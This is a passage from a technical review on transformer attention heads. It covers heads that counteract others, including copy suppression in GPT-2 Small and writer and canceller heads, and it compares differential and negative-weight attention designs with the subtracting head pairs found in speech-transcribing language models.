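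Some of these features attend positively to the current token and negatively to the previous one. Jermyn and colleagues call this a common motif and suggest that it may detect changes between neighbouring tokens. It looks like subtraction between heads, but for a single feature rather than for the heads as a whole. However, two opposed heads need not be involved, because the negative weights come from fitting the substitute and the positive part can come from a built-in pattern that stays at the current token. Jermyn and colleagues present all these findings as preliminary.

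The objection applies less to the KQ circuit than to the OV circuit. Directions in an OV circuit add linearly, so one can subtract from another within the same head. Directions in a KQ circuit all contribute to the same scores before the softmax, which gives the head a single set of positive weights, so subtracting one attention pattern from another still takes at least two heads. Ahmad and colleagues treat the KQ circuit differently for the related reason that several similarity measures interfere when mixed under one softmax.

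Heads may also cooperate in groups larger than two. In the round-number example of three heads sharing two regression tasks, every pair of heads has a KQ cosine of −0.5, and the OV cosines range from −0.32 to −0.80, so a search for mirrored pairs would find none. Testing for this kind of cooperation requires choosing a task first, then examining all the heads that contribute to it.

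## Do language models contain heads that counteract other heads?

Yes, several language models contain heads that lower the score of a token that other heads raise. The best-studied one, in GPT-2 Small, mostly acts when earlier layers predict a word that already appears in the text. But two heads can have opposing outputs without having mirrored weights. The known cases all differ from the regression pair in their circuits, their position in the model or the benefit of having both heads.

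### Heads that write against the right answer

Heads that counteract other heads were first noticed as an oddity in 2023, when Kevin Wang and colleagues worked out how GPT-2 Small does the indirect-object task. In this task, a model reads a sentence such as "When Anna and Tom reached the park, Tom threw the ball to" and should continue with "Anna", the name that occurs only once. Heads called name movers attend to "Anna" and raise its score. A few other heads, the negative name movers, also attend to "Anna" but lower its score. This makes the right answer less likely, but not by enough to change the model's answer.

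Catherine Olsson and colleagues had seen a similar effect in repeated text in 2022. When a token recurs, an induction head predicts the token that followed it last time, while an anti-induction head lowers the predicted token's score.

McDougall and colleagues suspected that both findings were side effects of one general behaviour. They scored heads from several model families on both tasks. Among heads with positive scores on both, the two scores were strongly correlated. On this account, both kinds of head lower the score of whatever token the model is about to copy, whether it is a name or part of a repeated sequence, and copying happens to be correct in these two tasks.

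### Copy suppression in head L10H7

McDougall and colleagues studied one of the negative name movers, L10H7 (head 7 in layer 10, counting from zero), on ordinary web text. In the text "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" again, because a word that has occurred once is more likely to occur again. L10H7 computes its query from the residual stream at "and", which now contains this prediction, so the head attends back to the earlier "love". Its OV circuit then lowers the score of "love", which leaves more probability for "war". McDougall and colleagues call this behaviour copy suppression.

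The weights of L10H7 fit this description. A model scores each token by taking the dot product of the final residual stream with that token's unembedding vector. For each of the about 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary, McDougall and colleagues calculated how L10H7 would change all the scores if it attended only to that token. In 84.7% of cases, the attended token was among the ten whose scores fell most. Many of the exceptions were function words such as "of" and "the", which a model has little reason to copy. On real text, when the head gave a token more than 10% of its attention, 78% of the time that token was among the ten most suppressed.

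In a test of the head's KQ circuit, the query was a token's unembedding vector, as if the model were predicting that token. The highest-scoring key belonged to the same token in 95.7% of cases. When the query represented the current token instead, the matching key typically ranked between 60th and 80th. The circuit therefore matches predictions to earlier tokens. The second test was needed because GPT-2 Small uses one matrix for both embeddings and unembeddings, so the first result could have meant only that the head attends to copies of the current token.

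### How much of the head this explains

McDougall and colleagues then removed everything from L10H7 except copy suppression. At each position, they kept only what the head reads from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and replaced the rest with averages. From what was left, they kept only the part that points directly against the attended token's unembedding vector. They measured the result with

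$$1 - \frac{D_{\text{reduced}}}{D_{\text{ablated}}}$$

Here $D_{\text{ablated}}$ is the average KL divergence between the intact model's predictions and its predictions without the head's direct effect on the output. $D_{\text{reduced}}$ is the same quantity when the reduced head replaces the full one. The measure is 1 if the reduced head does everything the full head does, and 0 if it is no better than removing the full head's direct effect. The result was 76.9%, which is a share of the head's average effect on predictions, not the share of texts on which it suppresses copying.

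The reduced head recovers 82% of the full head's average effect on loss, but only 45% if increases and decreases in loss both count as positive. The same procedure recovers more than half the effect of many other late heads, though the percentage is highest for L10H7.

The procedure is also a weak test of attention, because the tokens it keeps retain their original attention weights. When McDougall and colleagues recalculated the attention using only the unembedding direction of each candidate token, they recovered just 25% of the effect. Including related words and fitting a correction for each token raised this to 61%. Something else in the residual stream evidently helps direct the head's attention, but they did not identify it.

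The head improves the model only slightly on average. Removing its direct effect raises the loss by about 0.01, from about 3.03. It worsens predictions on almost as many tokens as it improves them, and the 5% of cases where it matters most account for half of its benefit. In a sample of those cases, 80% met the criteria for copy suppression.

### Why would training produce a suppression head?

McDougall and colleagues offer three possible reasons why models learn suppression heads. The first is that these heads may reduce overconfidence. Raising a probability from 0.98 to 0.99 lowers the loss slightly when the prediction is right and raises it by more when the prediction is wrong. L10H7 makes the model less confident, and removing its direct effect turns a slightly overconfident model into a slightly underconfident one. The second is that early layers copy too readily and later heads correct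 them. The third is that sharing one matrix between embeddings and unembeddings makes a model tend to repeat the current token. However, suppression heads also appear in models that don't share this matrix, so the third reason can't be the whole explanation.

If suppression corrects copying, it should develop after copying does. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, found this order in three Pythia models, which are open language models with saved copies from throughout training. Early in training, these models tend to pick the wrong name in the indirect-object task. At its worst, the smallest model (160 million parameters) picks the right one of the two names only 32% of the time. A set of heads that copy the repeated name is partly responsible, and replacing their outputs with averages improves the answers.

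In the fully trained 160M model, one head gives 93% of its attention to the second mention of the repeated name and strongly lowers that name's score. At the point in training where the model performs worst, this head gives the same position less than 1% of its attention and hardly affects the score. A thousand steps later, its attention there has reached 85% and the model's answers have begun to recover. Dahiya and Blondin also copied the mature head's weights into the early model and left everything else unchanged. This closed 35% of the gap between the early and final models' preference for the right name. In two larger models, it closed 68% and 41% of the gap.

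These heads help with the task because they lower the wrong name, whereas the negative name movers in GPT-2 Small lower the right one. The order of development is consistent with correction but doesn't prove it, since Dahiya and Blondin point out that the order might come from the training data. They say a proper test would change how copying develops and then measure the effect on suppression.

### Self-repair

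Suppression heads are one cause of self-repair, because they suppress less when we remove the components they respond to. Suppose the name movers add 3 to a name's score and a suppression head subtracts a third of whatever they add, for a net contribution of 2. If we remove the name movers, the suppression head subtracts nothing, so the score falls by 2 instead of 3.

McDougall and colleagues ablated the three name movers in GPT-2 Small and measured how much each later component changed its contribution to the score difference between the two names. Two suppression heads, L10H7 and L11H10, accounted for 39% of the total compensation. Much of the rest came from backup heads, which normally attend less to a name that the name movers have copied. When the name movers are ablated, the backup heads attend more to the name and raise its score.

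McDougall and colleagues confirmed in a separate test that the suppression heads depend on the name movers. When they replaced the name movers' outputs with outputs from other sentences, both suppression heads lost almost all of their preference for attending to the right name. The 39% figure covers repair on only one narrow task, and repair also has other causes.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for self-repair on ordinary text in models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Llama families. They compared a head's direct contribution to the correct token's score with how far that score fell after they ablated the head. If the head contributes 0.5 and the score falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. They found that repair is common in later layers but incomplete, and varies greatly from token to token. They also found that ablating a head that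 was helping sometimes improves the model's prediction.

Rushing and Nanda attribute perhaps 30% of this repair to layer normalisation. Removing a head's output usually shortens the residual stream vector. The final normalisation then scales up whatever is left, including the other components' support for the correct token. This happens even when the ablated head is in the last layer, where no later head can respond. So an ablation that has a smaller effect than expected is not enough to show that a model contains a suppression head.

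The regression pair has no self-repair of either kind, since its model has only one layer and no layer normalisation.

### Writers and cancellers

Function-vector heads output the task that a prompt's examples demonstrate. For instance, adding their combined average output to a new prompt can make a model give antonyms without any examples. In *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, Han-yu Wang (2026) looked for opposing heads among candidate function-vector heads in Pythia models with 410 million, 1 billion and 1.4 billion parameters.

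Each prompt contains four examples and a query. Each example is a pair of digits from 0 to 7, labeled A or B according to a hidden rule. In one family of tasks, which Wang calls hierarchical, the rule might be that the digits add up to more than 7. In the other, modular family, it might be that their sum is divisible by 3. Three models and two families make six settings.

Wang selected heads whose contribution to the answer depended on the example labels, then measured each head's effect on pairs of prompts that had the same query but different rules. Writers are heads that push the model towards the correct label, and cancellers are heads that push it away. The six settings contained 54 writers and 27 cancellers, counting a head once for each task in which it qualified. Wang's procedure differs from the usual one for finding function-vector heads, so the two might select different heads.

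Wang then ablated each group on 500 new prompts per setting. The table shows how zero ablation changed the difference between the log-probabilities of the correct and incorrect labels.

| Setting | Writers removed | Cancellers removed | Sum of the two | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical, 410M | −0.25 | +0.29 | +0.04 | 0.00 |
| Hierarchical, 1B | −0.56 | +0.16 | −0.40 | −0.43 |
| Hierarchical, 1.4B | −0.32 | +0.15 | −0.17 | −0.13 |
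| Modular, 410M | −0.39 | +0.16 | −0.23 | −0.14 |
| Modular, 1B | −0.99 | +0.21 | −0.79 | −0.78 |
| Modular, 1.4B | −0.49 | +0.13 | −0.36 | −0.38 |

Removing both groups has nearly the same effect as the sum of removing each one separately. In the first row, the two effects also cancel, so anyone who ablated all fourteen heads together would have concluded that they did nothing. But this exact cancellation depends on the type of ablation. When Wang replaced each head's output with its average in the same setting, ablating both groups lowered the difference by 0.17.

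Near-additivity is not evidence that writers and cancellers cooperate, because two unrelated heads would also have nearly additive effects as long as later components' outputs didn't change much in response. Heads contribute to token scores by addition, and the difference between two tokens' log-probabilities equals the difference between their scores.

Accuracy is a clearer measure of whether the heads cooperate. Zero-ablating the cancellers raised accuracy in all six settings, by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points, whereas removing either head of the pair in the regression model more than triples the estimated error.

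The size of this improvement is hard to interpret because the models' accuracies on these tasks are only between 54.6% and 60.8%. If the queries are spread evenly over the 64 possible pairs of digits, always choosing the more common label would be correct about 61% of the time in the hierarchical family and 71% in the modular one. Part of the improvement might therefore come from the models choosing the more common label more often.

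Wang also tested whether cancellers oppose the correct answer regardless of the content they attend to. For the strongest canceller in each setting, Wang kept the attention weights fixed and shuffled the value vectors among the positions. On average, this gives the output the head would produce if it attended evenly to all positions. Shuffling removed between 52% and 83% of the head's negative contribution, so most of the opposition depends on which content gets the most attention rather than on a constant bias against the correct label.

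A head's role can also change with the task. Both groups keep their roles across the hierarchical and modular families, but removing the 410M model's hierarchical cancellers lowers the score of correct antonyms by 1.56, so those heads support the right answer on the antonym task. Since the weights are the same in both tasks, "canceller" describes what a head does on a particular task, not a fixed sign of its OV circuit. One of He and colleagues' three-head regression models also contains a head that is negative for one task and positive for another, but in that model both roles can be seen in the head's weights.

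### Head L1H5 and partly reversed attention

L10H7 reverses what it writes but not where it attends, whereas head L1H5 of GPT-2 Small has partly reversed attention. L1H5 attends to tokens from the same category as the current one, so "dog" attends to "cat" and "red" attends to "blue". But "dog" doesn't attend to "dog", even when the word occurs several times. If the text contains no related token, the head attends to the first position.

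We can reproduce this with two numbers per token, one for its category and one for its identity within the category. Let "dog" be (1, 0.6), "cat" (1, −0.6) and "red" (−1, 0.6). Suppose the KQ circuit scores two tokens by multiplying their category numbers and subtracting the product of their identity numbers. Then "dog" scores 1.36 with "cat", 0.64 with itself and −1.36 with "red". This circuit has an eigenvalue of 1 in the category direction and −1 in the identity direction.

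The real head behaves in much the same way. The symmetric part of its KQ circuit is enough to reproduce the pattern. In one decomposition, 33 of that part's 64 eigenvalues are negative. Setting the negative eigenvalues to zero weakens the avoidance of identical tokens, and making them positive reverses it, while related tokens still attract attention.

The number of negative eigenvalues is not remarkable in itself. The score of a token with itself can always be written as

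$$(Kx)^\top (Qx) = \tfrac{1}{4}\,\|(K+Q)x\|^2 - \tfrac{1}{4}\,\|(K-Q)x\|^2$$

so almost every head has some directions in which a token scores negatively with itself. What distinguishes L1H5 is that the token embeddings lie along those directions strongly enough to change where the head attends.

L1H5 has no known reversed partner. A mirrored head in the same layer would attend most to unrelated tokens, less to identical tokens, and least to related ones, and its OV circuit would be the opposite of L1H5's.

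### Opposed heads in one layer of a small model

Small models trained on a single task come closer to the regression pair, because their opposed heads can share a layer. In *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, Adhikari (2025) trained one-layer models on a simplified version of the indirect-object task with six names. A one-head model narrows the answer to the two names in the prompt but can't choose between them, while a two-head model gets every answer right. The two models have the same number of weights, so the improvement comes from the second attention pattern.

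One head adds roughly equal amounts to the scores of both names, while the other raises the correct name's score and lowers the wrong one's. If each of these changes has size $a$, the correct name gets $a + a = 2a$ and the wrong name gets $a - a = 0$. As in the regression pair, the heads cancel an unwanted common part, and neither is enough by itself.

However, the circuits are not mirrored. The largest negative eigenvalue in the KQ circuit is about −5.2 for the first head and −17.5 for the second, so both KQ circuits have a strong negative direction. The first head's OV circuit copies, while the second's copies in some directions and reverses in others. Adhikari also notes that the heads' roles are not fully separate, since the second head also contributes a little to the common part.

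*Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (Urdshals and Urdshals, 2025) found a copying head and a copy-suppressing head in a one-layer model that sorts lists of ten numbers. The copying head raises the score of a number it attends to, and the suppressing head lowers it. The heads took on these opposite roles when neighbouring numbers in the sorted lists were on average 2.2 apart. When the average gap was 4.7, both heads copied, and each handled its own ranges of numbers.

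The suppressing head can't respond to what the copying head wrote, because both read the same input. In this respect the two heads are more like a subtracting pair or an opposite-signed pair than like L10H7 and the components it corrects. We can't tell from their OV circuits alone which kind of pair they are. Urdshals and Urdshals also found that suppression makes this model more confident, whereas L10H7 makes GPT-2 Small less confident. They suggest that suppression heads adjust confidence in whichever direction suits the model's accuracy.

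### How these cases compare with the regression pair

| | KQ circuit | OV circuit | Layers | Gain from acting together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression pair | Positive in one head, negative in the other | Same sign as KQ in each head | Same | Large, and each head needs the other |
| L10H7 and earlier copying components | Positive in L10H7: attends to the predicted token | Negative in L10H7 | L10H7 comes later | Small average improvement in loss |
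| Writers and cancellers | No mirroring shown; cancellers attend less to the example labels | Opposed effects on the rule tasks, but not on every task | Overlapping; most cancellers follow at least one writer | None on the rule tasks |
| L1H5 | Positive for category, negative for identity | No known opposition | No known partner | No known partner |
| Adhikari's two heads | Strong negative directions in both | One copies, the other partly reverses | Same | Large: one head can't choose between the names |

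L10H7 differs most clearly from the heads in the regression models in the signs of its circuits. Its KQ circuit is positive and its OV circuit is negative, whereas a regression head's KQ and OV scales always have the same sign, at least on a single task. A regression head with L10H7's signs would subtract the $y$ values of the examples most like the query, which would move the prediction away from the right answer. The combination works in L10H7 because the head reverses part of an existing prediction.

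*Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) describes heads with the same combination in a small trained model. The model continues sequences in which each vector is a linear map of the previous one plus a constant. Several heads in its second layer have KQ circuits close to the identity matrix, so they attend to similar vectors, and their OV circuits copy those vectors with a minus sign. The residual stream already approximates the right output by this point, so these heads also modify an existing prediction.

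Another difference is that the two regression heads depend on each other, since each has to remove the plain average that the other writes. Copy suppression depends on copying, but copying is useful on its own, since GPT-2 Small performs almost as well with the suppression head L10H7 removed.

### Larger models

McDougall and colleagues found copy suppression in models as large as Pythia-6.9B and in the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama-2. The strongest suppression heads in Llama-2 have much smaller direct effects than those in GPT-2 Small, perhaps because larger models spread the suppression over more heads. On the indirect-object task, the Llama-2 heads didn't divide into positive and negative ones.

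More recent work also finds suppression in larger models, but rarely in heads that only suppress. *Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (2025) examined questions with several right answers, such as the cities of a country. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, attention in the later layers lowers the scores of answers the model has already given. Across the models studied, heads that often raise the scores of answers also tend to lower them often. Most heads do a moderate amount of both, so calling them positive or negative would be misleading.

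Heads can also suppress an answer when a question is negated. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) selected five heads in Google's Gemma 3 12B and replaced their outputs on negated prompts with their outputs on the same prompts without the negation. This moved the gap between the original and alternative answers by 21.4% on a normalised scale, compared with 2.1% for random sets of heads from the same layers. For one of the five, restoring only the information it took from the answer tokens raised the log-probability of the original answer by 0.129, so this head lowers the original answer's probability when the question is negated. In the 4B model, a separately chosen set of five heads moved the gap by 29.5%, but random heads moved it by 12.0%, so the effect there is less specific to the chosen heads.

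*How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) gives suppression a smaller role. When a phrase negates "Europe", attention in the middle layers lowers the scores of related words such as "Europeans". But it more often builds a representation of the negated concept, which contributes more to the answer. Both studies examine what heads write, and neither shows that any head has a mirrored partner.

### Searching for mirrored pairs

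Several papers compare heads by their weights, but many of their measures ignore the sign. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) compares where heads read and write using the products $OV^\top OV$ and $OV\,OV^\top$. Negating the OV circuit leaves both products unchanged, so they can't distinguish an opposite-signed copy of a head from an exact copy. The paper also compares the OV matrices directly, which preserves the sign but covers only one of a head's two circuits.

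*Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) compares the subspaces that heads use. A matrix and its negative span the same subspace, so a high affinity could mean either agreement or opposition. The method could narrow down the candidate pairs before a search checks their signs.

*The SuperActivator Mechanism* (2025) does test the sign of both circuits, across vision and text models. For a given concept, such as an object in an image, it measures whether tokens that contain the concept attend to one another and whether the head reinforces the concept. Every concept had at least one head that was significantly positive on both measures, and the median concept had six. These heads match the positive half of a regression pair. The paper selects for positive values, so it doesn't look for the negative half, but the same measurements could identify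 heads in the same layer that are negative on both.

A head that counteracts another on one concept might differ from it on everything else, so the two aren't necessarily a mirrored pair. To identify a mirrored pair, a search would have to compare the heads' full KQ and OV circuits, including their signs.

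## What happens when subtraction between attention maps is built in?

Language models whose heads subtract one attention map from another by design reach a slightly lower loss than ordinary transformers of the same size. The design's inventors attribute this to cancelling attention to irrelevant text, while later work places more emphasis on the negative attention weights that subtraction allows. The clearest evidence for the role of negative weights comes from a model that has no other way to subtract. The two explanations are hard to separate in ordinary language models.

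### How differential attention works

Ye, Dong and colleagues, at Tsinghua University and Microsoft Research, introduced differential attention in *Differential Transformer* (2024). Each head has two query matrices and two key matrices, which produce two softmax maps $a^{(1)}$ and $a^{(2)}$, but only one value matrix. In the notation used so far, the head computes

$$\sum_i \left(a^{(1)}_{ij} - \lambda\, a^{(2)}_{ij}\right) V z_i$$

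The factor $\lambda$ is learned. In the original design, all heads in a layer share one $\lambda$, which is initialized to 0.2 in the first layer and close to 0.8 in the deepest ones.

Suppose there are five positions and only the first is relevant. The first map gives it a weight of 0.4 and each of the others 0.15, while the second map gives every position 0.2. With $\lambda = 0.75$, subtracting $\lambda$ times the second map from the first leaves 0.25 at the relevant position and cancels the attention to the others. The weights now sum to $1 - \lambda$ instead of 1, but the original design rescales each head's output to a standard size afterwards.

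If $\lambda$ rises to 0.9, the same two maps give 0.22 for the relevant position and −0.03 for each of the others, so the head subtracts what the irrelevant positions contain. Skianis, Meladianos and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Backpack Language Models*, work out exactly which weights are possible. For $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, a head can get arbitrarily close to any weights that sum to $1 - \lambda$, provided the negative ones total at most $\lambda$ in absolute value.

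A single softmax can nearly match the pattern with zeros, but it needs a larger gap between scores than cancelling noise by subtraction does. To give the relevant position 99% of the attention, a single softmax would need that position's score to exceed the others by about 6, whereas the first map in the example needs a gap of only about 1. A single softmax cannot produce the pattern with negative weights.

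### The original experiments

Ye and colleagues trained ordinary and differential transformers of five sizes, from 830 million to 13.1 billion parameters, on about 10 billion tokens each. Both kinds used the same modern architecture except for the attention. According to curves fitted to the results, a differential model with 6.8 billion parameters matches an ordinary one with 11 billion. In longer runs with 3-billion-parameter models, a differential model trained on 160 billion tokens matched an ordinary one trained on 251 billion.

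These savings reflect small differences in loss. Loss falls slowly as models grow, so matching even a small improvement by scaling takes many more parameters.

| Test | Ordinary | Differential |
|---|---|---|
| Validation loss, 1.4B model (lower is better) | 3.087 | 3.062 |
| Average of seven benchmarks, 3B model, no examples | 55.4% | 56.2% |
| The same benchmarks with five examples | 56.4% | 58.0% |
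| Retrieving two of six facts from 4,000 tokens | 55% | 85% |
| News summaries judged free of hallucination (XSum) | 44% | 53% |
| Largest attention score before the softmax | 318 | 38.8 |

The gains are largest in retrieval, where irrelevant text is the main obstacle. When the answer was at the end of the context, the differential model gave it 0.40 of its normalised attention, compared with 0.09 in the ordinary model. The summarization scores are less certain because they rest on 100 samples judged by another language model, GPT-4o. The much smaller attention scores in the last row fit the idea that subtraction lets a model focus without needing large scores.

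Ye and colleagues also checked whether other parts of the design could explain the lower loss. Giving the ordinary model fewer, wider heads left its loss at 3.088, and adding the rescaling brought it only to 3.086. But removing the rescaling from the differential model raised its loss to 3.122, worse than the ordinary model's. They attribute the increase to unstable training.

### The 2026 revision and independent comparisons

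*Differential Transformer V2* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2026) removes the rescaling. If the values are uncorrelated, a head that spreads its attention evenly over 8,192 positions produces an output about 90 times smaller than one that attends to a single position. Rescaling magnifies that output about 90 times, which led to very large gradients in big training runs.

Version 2 also calculates a separate $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, for every token and head. A head's output can then be close to zero if its two maps are equal and $\lambda$ is close to 1. Ye and colleagues consider this important for stable training and for avoiding heads that direct their attention to a default token. But they list other designs that allow near-zero output without negative weights, for instance by adding a learned term to the softmax denominator.

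At one trillion training tokens, the loss was 0.02 to 0.03 lower than an ordinary transformer's, about the same gap as in the 2024 experiment. The runs were still in progress in January 2026, and Ye and colleagues had not reported benchmark results. Subtracting heads that did not share keys and values made training unstable and raised the loss. That makes sense, since equal attention cancels only if both maps read the same values.

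Independent comparisons show smaller benefits. Kobyzev, Ghaddar and colleagues (2025), in *Integral Transformer*, trained several designs on the same data and averaged their scores on eight benchmarks. They used differential attention only in the upper half of the layers, which worked slightly better than using it in every layer. The differential model scored 40.5 against 39.8 for ordinary attention at 125 million parameters, and 47.6 against 47.2 at 1.2 billion. The smaller model's gain comes entirely from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. On the other seven benchmarks, it scored slightly lower on average than ordinary attention.

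Skianis and colleagues found almost no difference at 70 million parameters. The differential transformer had a perplexity of 21.00 and the ordinary one 21.09, with one run of each. (Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so lower is better.)

### Cancelling noise or allowing negative weights?

Kong, Jang and Kwak (2025), in *Understanding Differential Transformer Unchains Pretrained Self-Attentions*, trained their own differential transformer to see what its heads do. The two maps in each head were very similar, but differed more on the tokens that received the most attention. This is what we would expect if the subtraction cancels noise, because it leaves only the difference between the maps.

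After the subtraction, fewer weights outside the bottom layers were close to zero than in an ordinary transformer, and a substantial share of the weights there were negative. This is compatible with low total attention to irrelevant text, since positive and negative weights can offset each other. Kong and colleagues conclude that the model uses negative weights to process irrelevant tokens rather than just ignoring them. Their measurements show that negative weights are common, but not that they cause the lower loss.

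Kong and colleagues found two other differences that could contribute. Heads in the differential model duplicated one another less, and using fewer, wider heads alone did not have this effect. Training was also smoother, but much of this advantage disappeared when $\lambda$ was not learned.

Kobyzev and colleagues tested noise reduction without negative weights. Each head in their Integral Transformer averages several sets of query-key scores before applying a single softmax, so random fluctuations in the scores partly cancel while every weight stays positive. With eight sets, the model scored 41.2 at the smaller size and 48.9 at the larger, beating differential attention at both sizes, so a gain of this size does not require negative weights. Kobyzev and colleagues suspect that negative weights can do harm, because 41% of the differential model's weights on the beginning-of-text token were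 negative, and other research suggests that attending to this token is useful.

Skianis and colleagues ran the most direct test of negative weights, using Backpack language models. A Backpack gives every word a fixed set of vectors, which roughly correspond to its senses, and predicts the next word from a weighted sum of these vectors. The weights come from an ordinary softmax, so the context can reduce the weight on the river sense of "bank" to almost zero but can't make it negative. Skianis and colleagues replaced this softmax with a difference of two softmaxes, then tried versions that each kept only part of the change.

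| How the model forms its sense weights | Perplexity | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| One softmax map | 24.60 | 0% |
| Two maps, one subtracted | 23.52 | 100% |
| Two maps, added | 24.30 | 28% |
| One map times a learned positive factor | 24.51 | 9% |
| Differential form with $\lambda$ fixed at 0 | 24.55 | 5% |
| Cog Attention | 24.72 | −11% |

Most of the improvement depends on subtraction, since a second map and a flexible total weight explain little of it. In a Backpack at least, adding two maps works much less well than subtracting one from the other. This is relevant to a proposal in *NDT* (2026), a sentiment-analysis model, that two maps should specialise in different concepts and reinforce each other.

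The Backpack result may not carry over to ordinary transformers. Skianis and colleagues point out that ordinary heads can already subtract through their value and output matrices, whereas a Backpack's sense vectors are fixed before the context weights them. Adding differential attention to the transformer layers that calculate the weights, as well as to the weights themselves, raised perplexity from 23.52 to 24.78. The advantage of using it for the sense weights also shrank with model size, from 4.4% at 70 million parameters to 2.5% at 350 million.

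### Designs with negative weights in a single map

Cog Attention, from *More Expressive Attention with Negative Weights* (2024), needs only one map. It applies the softmax to the absolute values of the scores and then restores their signs:

$$a_{ij} = \mathrm{sign}(s_{ij})\,\frac{e^{|s_{ij}|}}{\sum_m e^{|s_{mj}|}}$$

A head can therefore copy some tokens and delete others with the same OV circuit. On the regression task, one such head could add the $y$ values of examples similar to the query and subtract those of dissimilar ones.

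Cog Attention has had mixed results. It scored 40.3 in the smaller comparison by Kobyzev and colleagues, half a point above ordinary attention, but did slightly worse than a plain softmax in the Backpack. Negative weights alone are therefore not enough to ensure an improvement. One possible difficulty is that Cog Attention gives scores of 0.01 and −0.01 weights of equal size and opposite sign, while the weights in differential attention pass smoothly through zero.

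*XCTFormer* (2026), a time-series model, uses a learned mask to set the sign and size of each weight. It performs about 1.3% better than a version that clips all negative weights to zero. The two versions differ in little else, but the effect is modest and concerns a different kind of data.

Cancelling a common part and allowing negative weights are sometimes the same operation. *FAAST* (2026) reports that linear attention with only positive weights classified miniImageNet images at close to chance. Centring the weights raised accuracy to 32.3% with one example per class and 39.6% with the full set. Subtracting the average from unequal weights always makes some of them negative, so we can't tell from this experiment whether cancelling the common part or allowing negative weights mattered.

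In *ZeroS Linear Attention*, Lu and colleagues (2025) trace a similar common part back to softmax. Expanding the exponential gives a constant term, which puts some weight on every position regardless of its score and dilutes the head's focus in long texts. In the regression task, this constant term produces the plain average that an opposite-signed pair removes.

### Adding the idea to pretrained models

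Training a differential transformer from scratch is expensive, so Kong and colleagues developed a method called DEX for adapting existing models. It leaves the softmax map as it is and changes the output $H$ of selected heads to

$$H' = H - \lambda f(H)$$

where $f$ is a learned projection. They trained it on 887 million tokens, less than 0.01% of the original training data, and also updated the key, value and output matrices.

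DEX raised the average score of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on 11 benchmarks from 60.2 to 64.2. The best conventional fine-tuning method reached 61.9 with the same data. However, one benchmark of ambiguous pronouns (WSC) accounts for DEX's lead. The model's WSC score rose from 37.5 to 63.5, which Kong and colleagues attribute to better rejection of wrong antecedents. Without WSC, DEX averages 64.3 and LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, averages 64.4. Retrieval improved more clearly over the unadapted model, from 66.9% to 78.3%.

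We can't learn much about subtracting attention maps from DEX, because it has only one map per head. If $f$ is linear, as its description as a learned projection suggests, we can multiply $I - \lambda f$ into the head's OV circuit. The result is an ordinary head with different weights, so a standard head could have learned the same function without the new formula.

### How this differs from the regression pair

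Differential attention includes the regression pair as a special case. If $\lambda$ is 1 and the second KQ circuit is the negative of the first, the head subtracts two mirrored maps, apart from any rescaling. But the design doesn't require this, and Kong and colleagues found that the two maps in trained models are highly correlated, whereas mirrored maps would usually be negatively correlated. Trained differential heads are closer to subtracting pairs, whose two heads also attend to much the same positions.

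The total weight is also zero in the regression pair, whereas a differential head with $\lambda$ below 1 keeps part of the plain average. In *Learning to Solve Compositional Geometry Routing Problems* (2026), eight trained values of $\lambda$ range from 0.22 to 1.04 with a mean of 0.45, so a typical head would keep about half of that average. *FEAST* (2026), a model of gene activity in tissue, is closer in purpose to the regression pair. It assigns one map to positive relations and the other to negative ones, then subtracts a scaled copy of the negative map.

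### What built-in subtraction implies about ordinary heads

An ordinary transformer can represent a subtraction with a fixed $\lambda$ as a subtracting pair whose heads share values and have $O^{(2)} = -\lambda\, O^{(1)}$. Ye and colleagues (2026) consider two possibilities. Training may rarely produce such a pair, because two separate sets of weights have to become exact opposites. Or ordinary models may learn such pairs anyway, in which case building in the subtraction removes the duplicate output matrix and saves about a quarter of the attention parameters.

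A lower loss is compatible with both possibilities. In the original 1.4-billion-parameter comparison, each differential head reads values twice as wide as an ordinary head's, so reproducing its subtraction takes four ordinary heads. Matching the differential model's eight heads per layer would therefore take 32 ordinary heads, but the baseline has 16. An ordinary model could subtract in several places and still have a higher loss because each subtraction takes more heads.

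The 2026 experiments include an ordinary transformer with one and a half times the usual number of heads, which gives it as many parameters as the differential model. Its loss was also higher than the differential model's. A closer test would use twice the usual number of heads, one for each attention map in the differential model. The results so far suggest that ordinary heads do not get the full benefit of subtraction on their own, though they may still subtract to some extent.

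## Do ordinary pretrained models learn to subtract one head's attention from another's?

Some pretrained models do learn this subtraction, at least approximately. In each of three pretrained language models, Fedorchenko and Alumäe found two heads in the same layer that read the same values and write them in roughly opposite directions, so part of what they write cancels. However, they found these pairs while using the models to transcribe speech. On ordinary text, other researchers have found heads with reversed attention and later layers that undo what earlier layers wrote, but neither is a subtracting pair.

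### Feeding speech to a frozen language model

In the speech system, an encoder from the speech recogniser Whisper turns a recording into a sequence of vectors. A small network, the projector, merges every five consecutive vectors into one speech embedding, which has the same length as the vector for a text token. A language model receives the speech embeddings with the instruction "Transcribe the speech:" and writes the transcript.

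Fedorchenko and Alumäe trained only the projector, on about 100 hours of English read aloud. They froze the encoder and the language model, so the heads' weights could not adapt to speech. They trained three projectors for each of the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2-3B, Gemma 2-2B and Ministral 3-3B.

Each speech embedding covers a tenth of a second, so a single word usually takes up several of them. A head processing speech therefore has many more positions to attend to than it would in a written transcript, and softmax gives each of them some attention. This makes speech a good place to check whether ordinary heads ever subtract stray attention.

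To test a head, Fedorchenko and Alumäe set its attention scores for all speech positions to minus infinity, so it could attend only to the prompt and the transcript so far. They measured the damage by the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and inserted words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript.

The paper's main finding concerns induction heads, which attend to the speech of the word that comes next. Blocking the ten strongest induction heads in Llama raised the error rate from 3.3–3.6% to 7.1–8.3% across the three projectors, while blocking ten random heads from the same layers had almost no effect. The subtracting pairs instead attend mostly to the speech of the word the model has just written.

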